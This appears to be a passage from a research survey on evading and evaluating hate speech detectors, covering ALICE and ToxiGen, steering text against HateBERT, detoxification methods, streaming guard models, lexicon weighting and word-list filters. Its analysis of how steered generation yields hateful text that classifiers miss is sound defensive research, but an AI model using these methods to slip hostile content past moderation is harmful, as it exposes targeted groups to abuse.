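Using such a model here is not straightforward, because one veiled complaint rarely implies another. A remark about slow service neither implies nor contradicts a remark about cold soup, so a program that required each new message to follow from the seeds would reject nearly everything. The program would instead have to compare each message with a plain statement of the intended meaning, such as "The restaurant is bad". ElSherief and colleagues had annotators write statements of this kind for the implicit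 posts in *Latent Hatred*. Even with such a statement, the model would have to recognize that a diner's new respect for his own cooking implies a bad dinner, and hate speech detectors tend to miss much the same kind of inference.

Entailment models also work best on complete statements, which a word-by-word search doesn't have until it is nearly finished. Checking the finished message would avoid this problem, and so would building the text from larger pieces. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) takes the second approach, ranking whole steps of an argument by entailment and similarity together.

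It is unclear whether entailment models are reliable enough. When Frias tried one in place of the cosine, it gave a faithful rewrite a better score than a changed one in 83% of comparisons on one set of instructions, but in only 53% on a set written separately. The second set had 40 pairs, and its confidence interval runs from 36% to 71%, so the check could be moderately useful or worse than guessing.

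## Lowering the detector's score

The similarity term keeps a message only loosely similar to the seeds, while the detector term favors text that HateBERT does not flag. Ocampo and colleagues adapted the detector term from ALICE, the search method that Hartvigsen and colleagues developed for ToxiGen.

### The ToxiGen dataset

Much of the training data for detectors contains so many hostile mentions of minorities that a classifier can score well by treating any mention of a minority group as a sign of hate. In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are in toxic posts. A classifier that learns this shortcut flags harmless statements about a group and misses hostile ones that contain no abusive words. Hartvigsen and colleagues tried to remove this correlation by having GPT-3 write equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each of 13 groups.

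GPT-3 was prompted with harmless examples from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit, and it wrote more of each kind. Of the 274,186 resulting statements, 98.2% contain no word from a profanity list. ALICE produced 14,174 of the statements (about 5%). GPT-3 wrote the rest by ordinary sampling, which draws each word at random from the most probable candidates without a detector.

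Each statement gets its label from its prompt, so anything GPT-3 wrote after toxic examples counts as toxic. This greatly reduces the need for annotation, but the labels are often wrong. When crowdworkers read 8,960 of the statements, they judged only 57.9% of the ordinary outputs from toxic prompts to be toxic. Of the harmless labels, 90.0% were correct. Hartvigsen and colleagues later trained a classifier on these judgments and released its predictions for the whole dataset as a possible correction.

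### The prompt against the detector

ALICE ranks each candidate word *w* by two terms:

score(*w*) = λ₁ log *p*(*w*) + λ₂ log *c*(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is fluency, as in the combined score, and *c*(*w*) is the probability the detector assigns to a chosen label once the word is added. To generate hateful text that scores as harmless, ALICE uses a prompt with toxic examples and the label "harmless". It can also generate harmless text that scores as hateful, using harmless examples and the label "hateful". With restaurant reviews, this second approach might produce "The chilli was wicked and I'm dying to go back", praise that a crude complaint detector could flag.

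In both uses the prompt and the detector pull in opposite directions, and either can win. If the detector wins in the first use, the output is simply harmless. A result from Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, helps to show how often this should happen. They wanted text with a given attribute, such as formality, and applied Bayes' rule to the choice of each word. With "harmless" as the attribute, the rule gives:

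P(*w*, given that the finished text is harmless) ∝ P(*w*) × P(the finished text is harmless, given *w*)

All the probabilities also depend on the text so far. The right-hand side has the same form as ALICE's product when both weights are 1. If the detector could predict perfectly whether the finished text would be hateful, ALICE would therefore write only harmless text, even from a toxic prompt. Such a search can produce hateful text only when the detector makes mistakes.

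Suppose a model prompted with veiled complaints writes 70 complaints and 30 kind reviews. If a detector misses 30% of the complaints and passes every kind review, 21 complaints and 30 kind reviews get through, so complaints drop from 70% of the reviews written to 41% of those that pass. If the detector misses only 5% of the complaints, their share drops to about 10%.

### What happened on 125 prompts

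Hartvigsen and colleagues tested ALICE on 62 toxic and 63 harmless prompts. For each prompt, GPT-3 wrote one statement with ALICE and one with ordinary sampling, and annotators rated both for toxicity from 1 to 5.

| Result | Ordinary sampling | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from toxic prompts that annotators judged toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| Mean toxicity of outputs from toxic prompts | 3.75 | 2.97 |
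| Outputs from harmless prompts that annotators judged harmless | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Outputs from all prompts that fooled HateBERT | 16.8% | 26.4% |

The last row combines toxic statements that HateBERT missed with harmless ones that it flagged, as a share of all 125 outputs per method, so it is not a miss rate. HateBERT misclassified 33 outputs from ALICE and 21 from ordinary sampling. The difference could well be due to chance, since it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance if the two sets of outputs are treated as independent.

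The loss of toxicity is much clearer. Toxic prompts led to 42 toxic statements with ordinary sampling and 25 with ALICE, about the drop we would expect from the arithmetic of the restaurant example. Among ordinary outputs in the larger sample of 8,960 statements, HateBERT missed 26.9% of the toxic ones and flagged 11.4% of the non-toxic ones. A filter with those error rates would cut the toxic share from 67.7% to about 39%, close to ALICE's 40.3%. The match is partly luck, because ALICE favours words that score well rather than rejecting whole messages.

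In the larger sample, however, annotators judged 66.9% of ALICE's outputs from toxic prompts to be toxic, compared with 57.9% for ordinary sampling. HateBERT missed 59.0% of the toxic ALICE statements, more than twice its miss rate for toxic statements from ordinary sampling. If these miss rates also hold for toxic prompts alone, the valid yield (the share of outputs that are both toxic and missed) was about 39% with ALICE and 16% without.

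I would trust the smaller comparison more on whether steering reduces toxicity, because both methods used the same prompts. In the larger sample the prompts differed, so one method may have had more effective ones. But the smaller comparison has only 62 toxic prompts, too few to settle the size of the effect. If the larger sample's miss rates applied there, ALICE would have produced about 15 toxic statements that HateBERT missed, against 11 for ordinary sampling. ALICE's advantage could therefore be large or modest.

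Neither comparison isolates the effect of the detector term, because ALICE also uses beam search and ordinary sampling does not. Beam search tends to produce more predictable text. ToxiGen's ALICE statements have an average perplexity of 23.5, compared with 105.3 for the others (lower perplexity means a language model can predict the text more easily). A beam search without the detector would have shown how much of the change came from the search alone.

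### The same arithmetic as a safety method

Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that ALICE detoxifies text when the detector succeeds in steering the output away from toxic language. Lowering the detector's score is a standard safety method when the prompt is ordinary rather than toxic, and researchers had worked on it before ToxiGen. *DExperts* compares several versions of this method on 10,000 harmless openings of web texts. GPT-2 continued each opening 25 times, and Google's Perspective API scored the continuations.

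| Method | How it reduces toxicity | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | Adjusts the model's internal state using a toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| DAPT | Trains the model further on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | Scores each next word with a second model that can imitate toxic or non-toxic text | 21.7% | 60.0 |
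| DExperts | Favours words typical of a non-toxic model over those typical of a toxic one | 12.8% | 32.4 |

PPLM ran on only 1,000 of the openings because it is slow. DExperts reduced toxicity most, with little loss of fluency. Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged its text less toxic than plain GPT-2's 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. This is probably partly because most continuations of a harmless opening are harmless anyway.

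All of these openings were harmless, so the prompt and the steering mostly agreed. The DExperts experiments also tested conflicts between the two, using positive and negative sentiment. With steering toward positive text, 94.5% of continuations were positive after neutral openings, but only 36.4% were positive after openings that plain GPT-2 always continued negatively. A prompt can therefore still influence the output under quite strong steering, which is also why some of ALICE's output stays toxic.

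A detector's score falls when a program removes the hostility from a message, but also when the program keeps the hostility and expresses it in a way the detector misses. Researchers therefore can't distinguish detoxification from evasion by toxicity score alone, and the risk of confusing them is greatest for implicit hate.

This affects the most direct test of DExperts on implicit hate. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) replicated DExperts on the smallest GPT-2 model, with one continuation per prompt. On ordinary web text, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero. On prompts from ToxiGen, 1.5% of the continuations were toxic, and the researchers conclude that the method is brittle against implicit hate.

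The conclusion may be right, but the experiment gives it little support. Surana and colleagues scored the text only with Perspective, which they acknowledge may struggle with implicit hate, so the true share of toxic text could be well above 1.5%. They also report no result for plain GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts. If it had produced 10% toxic text, a drop to 1.5% would be a success. They describe ToxiGen as implicit hate, although half of it is harmless, so some of their prompts may have been harmless.

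They also report that DExperts took 2.0 seconds on web text, about ten times as long as plain GPT-2 (0.2 seconds), and 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen prompts. They attribute the increase from 2.0 to 3.2 seconds to the difficulty of the prompts, but they had also raised the length limit from 20 to 30 tokens. Generating 50% more tokens would account for nearly all of the increase.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) offers better evidence because it uses a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity. For the language model Pythia-1B, the average score of the most toxic continuation was .548 without any safety method. RAD, which steers word choice with a reward model (a model that scores text for a desired quality), lowered it to .286. Steering therefore seems to reduce implicit toxicity too, though the classifier may miss some of it.

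### Scoring a sentence before it is finished

All these methods have to choose each word before the sentence is complete. In the veiled complaint "The evening gave me a new respect for my own cooking", a detector could correctly pass every fragment up to "respect for", because none of them is a complaint. Only the last three words make the sentence a criticism, and by then the search has few choices left. Implicit hate often depends on its ending in the same way.

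Detectors trained only on complete messages may also give arbitrary scores to partial ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for reward models trained on human preferences between complete texts, because that training does not constrain the scores of fragments. In the paper's extreme example, every fragment scores zero until the last token, so the steering has no effect before then. The reasoning extends to HateBERT, which is also trained only on complete messages.

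Real detectors are less erratic than the theorem allows. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compares a reward model's scores for partial and complete responses to 50 prompts. The correlation was .51 after the first block of text and .97 after the third. In *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020), Madureira and Schlangen fed sentences word by word to five types of model, including BERT, the basis of HateBERT. The models kept most of their accuracy, but partial sentences impaired BERT more than the others. Training on sentences with the ends cut off helped.

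So the detector's early scores probably carry some information, but less than its later ones, and a beam search permanently drops openings that rank low. In ToxiGen, the search doesn't seem to have avoided naming the target group, though one might expect it to if HateBERT treats a group's name as a warning sign. In the larger sample, at least one annotator found a reference to the intended group in 78.3% of ALICE statements and 70.4% of ordinary ones.

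A better detector for this purpose would estimate how the finished text is likely to turn out. Yang and Klein train theirs on every prefix of each training text and give each prefix the label of the complete text. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues object in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) that this labels words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe text.

The objection is only partly right. If 100 of 1,000 reviews that begin with "The" are complaints, a classifier trained on all of them should learn the correct probability, .10. Longer openings are harder. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) notes that a dataset usually has only one or a few continuations of any given opening, so the classifier sees a label of 0 or 1 when the correct probability may be .40.

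Kavumba and colleagues avoid this by having language models write several continuations of each opening. A safety model scores the finished texts, and their average score becomes the training target for that opening. On a test of when guard models intervene in unsafe chatbot responses, their 8-billion-parameter model missed 4.9%, while a guard of the same size trained to find the point where a response becomes unsafe missed 7.9%. Looking ahead also appears to help detoxification. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes a method that estimates likely continuations and lowers GPT-2 Large's toxicity rate from 25.4% to 1.5%. The DExperts comparison reported 52.0% for plain GPT-2, so the results aren't directly comparable.

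Chatbot operators have the same problem when they check a response while the user is reading it. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe two errors that arise only in this setting: stopping a response that would have stayed safe, and stopping one after the user has seen the harmful part. When they first trained a guard on partial text, 98% of the unsafe responses in the training set were harmful from the first word, and the guard largely judged the user's request instead of the response. In a test that paired a safe and an unsafe response to the same request, it handled only 13.9% of pairs correctly.

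Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Judgment to Interference* that detectors trained on complete texts tend to stop harmful responses late. Their monitor, trained to judge responses word by word, reached an F1 above .95 after reading an average of 18% of each response, or roughly 55 words, since responses in their dataset average about 300 words. ToxiGen statements average only 90 characters, so every choice in a search for messages that short is based on less text than the monitor typically needed.

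The unreliable early scores affect which messages the search finds. Ocampo and colleagues' count of successes has a different flaw, but it doesn't depend on the early scores, because HateBERT scores each completed message again.

### A third label changes what counts as success

ALICE's detector had only two labels, toxic and harmless, so a low toxic score meant a high harmless score. HateBERT has three labels, so a low score for "implicit hate" can also mean a high score for "explicit hate", as Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge. A message that HateBERT labels explicit therefore counts as a success, although a platform using HateBERT would still remove it.

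The flaw can reverse the ranking of two messages. Suppose a review site removes all complaints, open or veiled, and its detector gives these invented probabilities:

| Review | No complaint | Open complaint | Veiled complaint | Score on the detector term (1 − veiled) | Outcome on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .05 | .90 | .05 | .95 | Removed |
| B | .60 | .05 | .35 | .65 | Published |

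The search ranks review A, which the site removes, above review B, which it publishes. Steering text away from one label doesn't determine which label it gets instead. DExperts reports a similar result for sentiment. On openings that plain GPT-2 always continued negatively, steering only away from negative sentiment made 4.4% of continuations positive, compared with 36.4% when the method also steered toward positive sentiment.

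The three-label term suits the narrower purpose of Ocampo and colleagues, who wanted to improve HateBERT's use of the label "implicit hate". For that purpose, labelling an implicit message explicit is an error. But a moderator needs to know whether the detector let the message through, and wouldn't count this error as a miss.

The size of the difference is unknown because Ocampo and colleagues don't report how many of their successes HateBERT labelled explicit. Their success rates are therefore upper limits on the share of messages that would have passed a filter built on HateBERT.

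## The lexicon penalty and the limits of word lists

The lexicon term penalizes words typical of explicit hate, which the detector term can miss. It gives a word the same weight in every sentence.

### Calculating a word's weight

Ocampo and colleagues calculated the weights from ISHate's own vocabulary instead of using a published lexicon. They started from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word *w* appears in a category *c* with how often it would appear there by chance:

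PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [P(*w*, *c*) ÷ (P(*w*) × P(*c*))] = log [P(*w* | *c*) ÷ P(*w*)]

Here P(*w* | *c*) is the word's frequency within the category and P(*w*) is its frequency overall. A word's score is its PMI with implicit hate minus its PMI with explicit hate. P(*w*) appears in both and cancels out, which leaves the logarithm of a frequency ratio:

score(*w*) = log *r*, where *r* = P(*w* | implicit) ÷ P(*w* | explicit)

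To get a weight between 0 and 1, the researchers put the score through a sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−score). With natural logarithms, this simplifies to:

*F*(*w*) = *r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

If someone collected equal amounts of implicit and explicit hate, a word's weight would be the share of its occurrences that fell in the implicit half. A weight of .5 means that the word is equally common in both. A weight of .045 means that it is about 21 times as frequent in explicit hate (.955 ÷ .045). These figures assume natural logarithms, but the paper doesn't state which base it uses. With base 2, which is also common for PMI, a weight of .045 would mean a factor of only about 8.

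As an example, suppose a review site has veiled complaints totalling 2,000 words and open complaints totalling 16,000 words.

| Word | Times in veiled complaints | Times in open complaints | Frequency ratio *r* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "disgusting" | 2 | 320 | 1/20 | .05 |
| "service" | 20 | 160 | 1 | .50 |
| "candle" | 3 | 1 | 24 | .96 |

The first two weights are sensible. The third, for "candle", depends on four occurrences, and three of them could come from a single diner who disliked the candles. Without that diner's text, the weight would be 0.

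### What the published weights record

Ocampo and colleagues print the fifteen lowest and the fifteen highest weights. Here are some of them, with ratios that assume natural logarithms:

| Word | Weight | More frequent in | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deport" | .045 | Explicit hate | 21 |
| A common swear word | .049 | Explicit hate | 19 |
| "invasion" | .082 | Explicit hate | 11 |
| "millions" | .118 | Explicit hate | 7 |
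| "celebrate" | .959 | Implicit hate | 23 |
| "eggs", "shirt", "google" | .965 | Implicit hate | 28 |
| "paint", "lucky" | .974 | Implicit hate | 37 |

The researchers describe the lowest-weighted words as derogatory, but only two of the fifteen are profanity, both forms of the same word. About six others come from American politics and the immigration debate, probably in large part because one of the seven datasets behind ISHate consists of tweets about immigrants and women. The penalty therefore steers the search away from the subject of immigration as well as from abuse. In a dataset with more veiled messages about immigration, "deport" might have a much higher weight.

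At the other end, the top-ranked words include "eggs" and "shirts", which Ocampo and colleagues note are neutral and could appear in any document. They most likely rank so high because the training set has only 866 implicit messages, compared with 7,007 explicit ones. The fifteen highest weights take only four values, and nine words share .965. The formula gives exactly these four values for words that occur once in the explicit messages and five, six, seven or eight times in the implicit ones, if the explicit messages contain about 4.6 times as many words in total. Other counts could give the same ratios, but so many ties usually mean that the counts are tiny.

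On that reading, the weight of "eggs" depends on six implicit messages at most, and several of them could be versions of one joke. Among thousands of words, some will have lopsided counts, and sorting by ratio puts those at the top. The low weights are better supported, since by the same arithmetic "deport" occurred roughly 100 times as often in explicit messages as in implicit ones.

The noise also affects the combined score less than the table suggests, because no weight can exceed 1. The highest-ranked word therefore has at most twice the lexicon factor of a neutral word at .5, while the swear word at .049 has about a tenth of the neutral word's factor. "Eggs" can overtake a neutral word only when their other factors are already close, but the penalty on profanity is hard to overcome. Adding the lexicon term raised the share of implicit hate in the output from 53.2% to 62.4%, so even rough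 weights seem to have some use.

Words missing from the lexicon are a bigger problem, because the program must replace their weight of 0 with a small positive number. A very small number is a strange choice because, at .0001, an ordinary word missing from ISHate would have a lexicon factor 1/490 of the swear word's. A word that appears in ISHate only in non-hateful messages has no meaningful ratio either, so it presumably counts as missing too. The search would then mostly reuse words from existing hateful messages, although the purpose was to add variety.

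The standard statistical remedy for both problems is to add some neutral occurrences to every count before taking the ratio. In the restaurant example, adding 2 to each veiled count and 16 to each open count lowers "candle" from .96 to .70 and leaves "disgusting" below .10. A word that appears in no review would have a weight of .50, which is reasonable when there is no evidence about it. ElSherief and colleagues used a more refined version of this method, the log-odds ratio with an informative Dirichlet prior, to find the words typical of each hate group's ideology.

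### Hostility without listed words

Most lexicons serve as filters. The simplest filters flag any message that contains a listed word. HurtLex, one of the best-known lexicons, sorts hurtful words in many languages into categories, and Hatebase is a crowdsourced collection of discriminatory terms. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) merges these two with seven other lists into one of 21,263 entries.

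A longer word list can't catch hostility that uses ordinary words, which language models can easily generate. In ToxiGen, 98.2% of statements contain no word from a profanity list, but that figure includes the harmless half of the dataset, where few swear words are expected. Calculated from the results Hartvigsen and colleagues give for each group, the share is about 99.5% for statements from harmless prompts and 96.8% for those from toxic prompts.

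As a filter, the list would flag 3.2% of the toxic half and 0.5% of the harmless half. Many statements in the toxic half aren't really toxic. In the test on 125 prompts, annotators agreed with the toxic label for only 67.7% of the ordinary outputs. If that share holds for the whole half, the list would catch only about 5% of the toxic statements there, even if every statement it flagged there were truly toxic.

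Classifiers do better on this dataset, though not well. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reports that Google's Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in a ToxiGen sample and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Amazon's service missed 51.9% and wrongly flagged 7.2%.

These results don't measure how often real hate speech avoids listed words. Hartvigsen and colleagues chose prompts to produce statements without profanity, and defined "implicit" as the absence of listed words. Their list can't be tested on the implicit statements, because it misses all of them by definition. *Latent Hatred* has a similar problem. ElSherief and colleagues filtered the tweets with two lists, Hatebase and NoSwear, before labelling, so both lists would catch almost nothing in that dataset, whatever their merits.

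A fairer test needs messages collected without using the list. ElSherief and colleagues compare several datasets by the share of hateful posts that contain a swear word, which is also the recall of a simple profanity filter.

| Source of the posts | Hateful posts with a listed swear word |
|---|---|
| Tweets found by searching for offensive terms | 73.9% |
| Tweets found by searching for Hatebase terms | 69.8% |
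| Random sample from the social network Gab | 28.2% |
| A white supremacist forum | 7.8% |
| *Latent Hatred*, after removal of listed words | 3.2% |

The first two figures are high because the researchers searched for such words. The Gab sample is the most informative, and a profanity filter would miss about 72% of its hateful posts. One platform's users don't represent everyone, though, and a list with more slurs and fewer general swear words might do somewhat better.

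In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool that the live-streaming platform Twitch offers streamers to screen chat messages. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets through channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only 7% of those from ToxiGen and 6% of those from *Latent Hatred*.

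Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the neutral name of the target group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. This shows that slurs have a very strong effect on AutoMod, but the experiment is not a pure test of word lists because AutoMod uses machine learning.

### Coded terms and changing vocabulary

Adding new terms to a list helps with some implicit hate. Of the six figures of speech that Wei and colleagues use to classify it, abbreviations, insider slang, idioms and some puns have fairly fixed forms, so a list could include them. Irony has no vocabulary of its own. For example, a diner who says he gained a new respect for his own cooking is being ironic without using any code word that could be added to a list. Metaphors are also hard to list because a writer can always invent a new one.

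Dogwhistles are coded terms that sound innocent to most readers but have a hateful meaning for insiders. *IYKYK* (2025) describes a glossary of 300 such terms and a method for finding extremist vocabulary from social and temporal patterns in online conversations. Both require someone who knows the community to confirm what a term means, and the term circulates while they do so.

Restaurant reviews are a harmless way to test how well a list of coded terms works. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) studied Chinese-language Google Maps reviews in which diners hide complaints behind puns or similar codes that other Chinese speakers will recognise. They read all 5,391 reviews from one dataset and found only 19 (0.35%) that used such a code.

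They then built a dictionary of coded phrases, searched a much larger collection for them, checked the results by hand and added any new phrases to the dictionary, repeating the process until no new ones appeared. The searches produced roughly 2,350 more reviews, of which about 880 contained coded language, a precision of about 37%. Reading reviews at random would have been around 100 times less productive, but most of the matches were still false alarms, and nobody knows how many codes the searches missed.

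Wan and colleagues also tested language models on the finished dataset. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance, with a precision of .77 and a recall of .79, while Gemini-2.5-Flash found 92% of the coded reviews at a precision of .67. Both were much more precise than the dictionary, but any imperfect filter becomes less precise when coded reviews are rarer. They make up about 12% of the test data and only 0.35% of ordinary reviews. If DeepSeek kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on ordinary reviews, its precision would drop to about 8%.

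Lists also go out of date. Franzese and colleagues point out that ordinary words can gain an insulting meaning while keeping the old one. "Snowflake", for example, is now a political insult but still refers to the weather. A list that includes the word blocks conversations about winter, while one that omits it lets the insult through. After several rounds of filtering, the researchers identified 19 such words. Together they have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones, so it is hard to tell the intended meaning from the word alone.

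*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes a method that updates a word list automatically, using word embeddings to find new terms related to those already on it. On 100,000 social media posts, classifiers with the updated lexicon were more accurate than those with the original. The study reports a recall of .93 and a precision of .86 for hate speech. These scores are high for a lexicon-based method, but the posts come from the dataset in which 73.9% of hateful tweets contain a swear word. The method would probably do much worse on messages with no distinctive vocabulary.

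### Harmless messages with listed words

Many words in hate lexicons also have neutral meanings. Of the 21,263 entries that Franzese and colleagues collected, 6,696 were distinct base words with usable dictionary entries. At least 2,503 of these, or 37%, had both an offensive and a neutral sense according to Wiktionary's labels. This estimate is fairly uncertain. When a small language model judged the definitions without seeing the words, it confirmed 2,427 of the 2,503 in one set-up and only 522 in another.

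False alarms are common even for words that seem clearly hateful. In the dataset of 24,802 tweets found by searching for Hatebase terms, annotators judged only 5.0% to be hate speech, so a filter that removed every match would have been wrong roughly 19 times out of 20. Franzese and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of up to 76% from the same study, which seems to count only the tweets that were offensive without being hateful. By either figure, most people who used these words were being rude or joking, which a platform's rules on hate speech wouldn't cover.

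General profanity is an even weaker sign of hate. *HateBench* (2025), a test of detectors on machine-written text, reports that 53% of the non-hateful samples from GPT-4 contained profanity, compared with 17% of those from the older GPT-3.5. These would be the false-alarm rates of a filter that flagged every swear word.

Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the word is the same and often only the speaker's identity differs. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) describe a contest dataset of 4,983 posts containing LGBTQ+ terms. They took the terms from HurtLex and added others with community advice. Annotators judged that 714 of the posts, about 14%, used a term in a reclaimed way. A filter built on the search terms would flag all of these. It would also flag many ordinary posts labelled "not reclaimed", since that group includes plain descriptive uses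 of words such as "trans".

The 14% can't be taken as a general rate, because Ferrando and colleagues kept posts that also contained words associated with pride in order to find more reclaimed uses. The true share may well be lower. Chance and Chang's figure of about 59% for three other slurs is probably also too high, because their annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group.

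A word list can't distinguish reclaimed uses of a slur from other uses. In the contest's Italian test set, one slur appears 14 times in reclaimed uses and 15 times in others. A list has to treat all 29 alike, so even a carefully compiled one will get at least 14 wrong.

Reading the whole post helps, but how much varies by language.

| Language | Share reclaimed | Annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Best average F1 from the text alone |
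|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | .60 | .90 |
| Spanish | 15% | .30 | .78 |
| English | 9% | .16 | .64 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement much as kappa does. In English, the annotators barely agreed on which uses were reclaimed, so the models' low scores are unsurprising. The Italian scores are partly inflated, because altered forms of one slur appeared 61 times in the test set and every use was reclaimed. Ferrando and colleagues also let contestants use the writers' profile descriptions in Italian and Spanish, but no system gained more than about .03 and over half did worse. Many profiles contain only a hobby or a city name.

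People who object to hate speech often quote it, and a word filter flags the quotation along with the original. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that language models available at the time also confused using a phrase with mentioning it. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced their errors. A word list can't be corrected this way because it doesn't represent who is speaking or why.

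Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when the writer clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless educational and empowering messages around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The phrases came from offensive posts, so the rate for everyday chat would be much lower. Still, a streamer who wants to discuss prejudice would have to turn the filter down, which would also let more abuse through.

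### What word lists still do well

A program can check a message against thousands of words almost instantly and with very little computing power. Speed matters in live chat, where a delay of a few seconds disrupts the conversation. Twitch lets streamers add their own blocked words and phrases to AutoMod. In the audit, some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and most of them contained specific slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch also uses a platform-wide blocklist. This earlier filtering removed 54.8% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender, but only 1.5% of the misogynistic ones. A fast list can therefore greatly reduce the number of messages that slower systems have to check for some kinds of abuse, but only slightly for others.

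Lists are also easy to inspect and correct. If a site blocks a harmless review because it contains "candle", anyone with access to the list can quickly find and delete the entry. The odd weight of "eggs" is visible because Ocampo and colleagues could print the extremes of their lexicon on a single page. A similar quirk inside HateBERT would be much harder to find, and removing it would probably mean retraining the model.

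Word lists are still used mainly to catch open abuse, and they do this reasonably well when the abuse contains well-known slurs. They miss some of it, such as the 933 explicitly hateful tweets that remained in *Latent Hatred* after filtering. A writer can say plainly that a group is diseased or inferior without using any word that belongs on a list.

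## Judging whether a missed message is really hateful

A detector's "not hateful" label is a miss only if the message is hateful. Researchers can't tell this from the combined score, so they ask people to read the output or, increasingly, have another language model do it.

### Miss rate and valid yield

The miss rate and the valid yield both start from the number of messages that people judge hateful and a detector misses. The miss rate divides this count by the number of hateful messages, and the valid yield divides it by the number of all generated messages. The valid yield therefore equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of generated messages that are hateful.

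Suppose four programs each write 100 restaurant reviews and try to get complaints past a detector that never flags a kind review. The numbers are invented.

| Program | Complaints written | Complaints missed | All reviews passed | Miss rate | Valid yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 24 | 44 | 30% | 24% |
| B | 50 | 30 | 80 | 60% | 30% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100% | 5% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | None | 0% |

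If a researcher counted every passed review as a success, programs C and D would both score 100%, although D writes only praise. The miss rate excludes D, which has no complaints to miss, but C still gets a perfect score for five complaints. B has the highest valid yield. This measure matters to anyone collecting training data, because people have to read and discard the rest of the output.

The two measures can diverge widely in practice. In the seed experiment that Ocampo and colleagues ran, HateBERT missed 83.3% of the implicit messages from mixed seeds and 80.2% of those from seeds about one group, so mixed seeds look marginally better. But only 17.0% of the mixed-seed output was implicit hate, compared with 72.7% of the one-group output. The valid yields are therefore about 14% and 58%. (Both are upper limits, because HateBERT may have labelled some of the missed messages explicit.)

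### Human judges

The ISHate annotators who judged the generated messages for Ocampo and colleagues also checked whether each message still targeted the group in the prompt. Their kappa of .793 was measured on the ISHate dataset, so their agreement on the generated messages could be higher or lower.

For their human study, Hartvigsen and colleagues chose 792 ToxiGen statements, none with a cosine similarity above .7 to any training statement, and had three annotators rate each one. The annotators were 51 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers from a pool of 156 who had experience labelling toxic language.

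Each annotator guessed whether a person or a machine had written the statement. They then gave two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how harmful the statement would be if an AI system had written it and one for how harmful it would be if a person had. Other questions covered the writer's apparent intent, positive stereotypes, sexual content, the group mentioned, and whether the statement claimed to be factual. The researchers took the higher of the two harm ratings and counted anything above 3 as toxic, 3 as ambiguous and anything lower as non-toxic.

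By this measure 30.2% of the statements were toxic and 4% ambiguous. It made no significant difference whether annotators imagined a human or a machine author, and for 90.5% of the statements, most annotators thought the author was human. The paper's abstract reports that 94.5% of toxic examples were hate speech, but that figure covers only statements that annotators had already judged toxic. If half of the 792 statements came from toxic prompts, as in the full dataset, at most about 60% of that half were toxic.

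All three annotators agreed on 55.2% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93.4%. It follows that two annotators picked at random agreed about 68% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, corrects this for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The study reports a Fleiss' kappa of .46. With observed agreement of 68%, that implies chance agreement of about 41% ((.68 − .41) ÷ (1 − .41) = .46), so the annotators' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. Krippendorff's alpha was higher, at .64, probably because it can count near misses as partial agreement. Fleiss' kappa counts "toxic" against "ambiguous" as the same size of disagreement as "toxic" against "non-toxic".

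High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label. In a larger sample, annotators judged a message warmly thanking a misogynistic online movement to be not hateful, probably because they didn't recognise the movement's name. Annotators' backgrounds may matter for the same reason. Based on the paper's percentages, about five of the 51 workers were Black, three were LGBTQ+ and two were Asian, although the statements concerned 13 minority groups.

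### Easy, medium and hard

Ocampo and colleagues also graded the implicit messages as easy, medium or hard for HateBERT, based on the target function (1 minus HateBERT's probability of "implicit hate"). They write that they divided the messages "equally", but the three groups differ greatly in size, so they presumably split the range of scores into equal thirds.

Every row of their published results fits that reading. HateBERT picks the most probable of three labels, so the winning label always has a probability of at least one third. If HateBERT gives "implicit hate" a probability below one third, as it does for a hard message, another label must win and it misses the message. For an easy message the probability is above two thirds, so HateBERT always catches it. A medium message falls between these thresholds, and HateBERT may catch or miss it.

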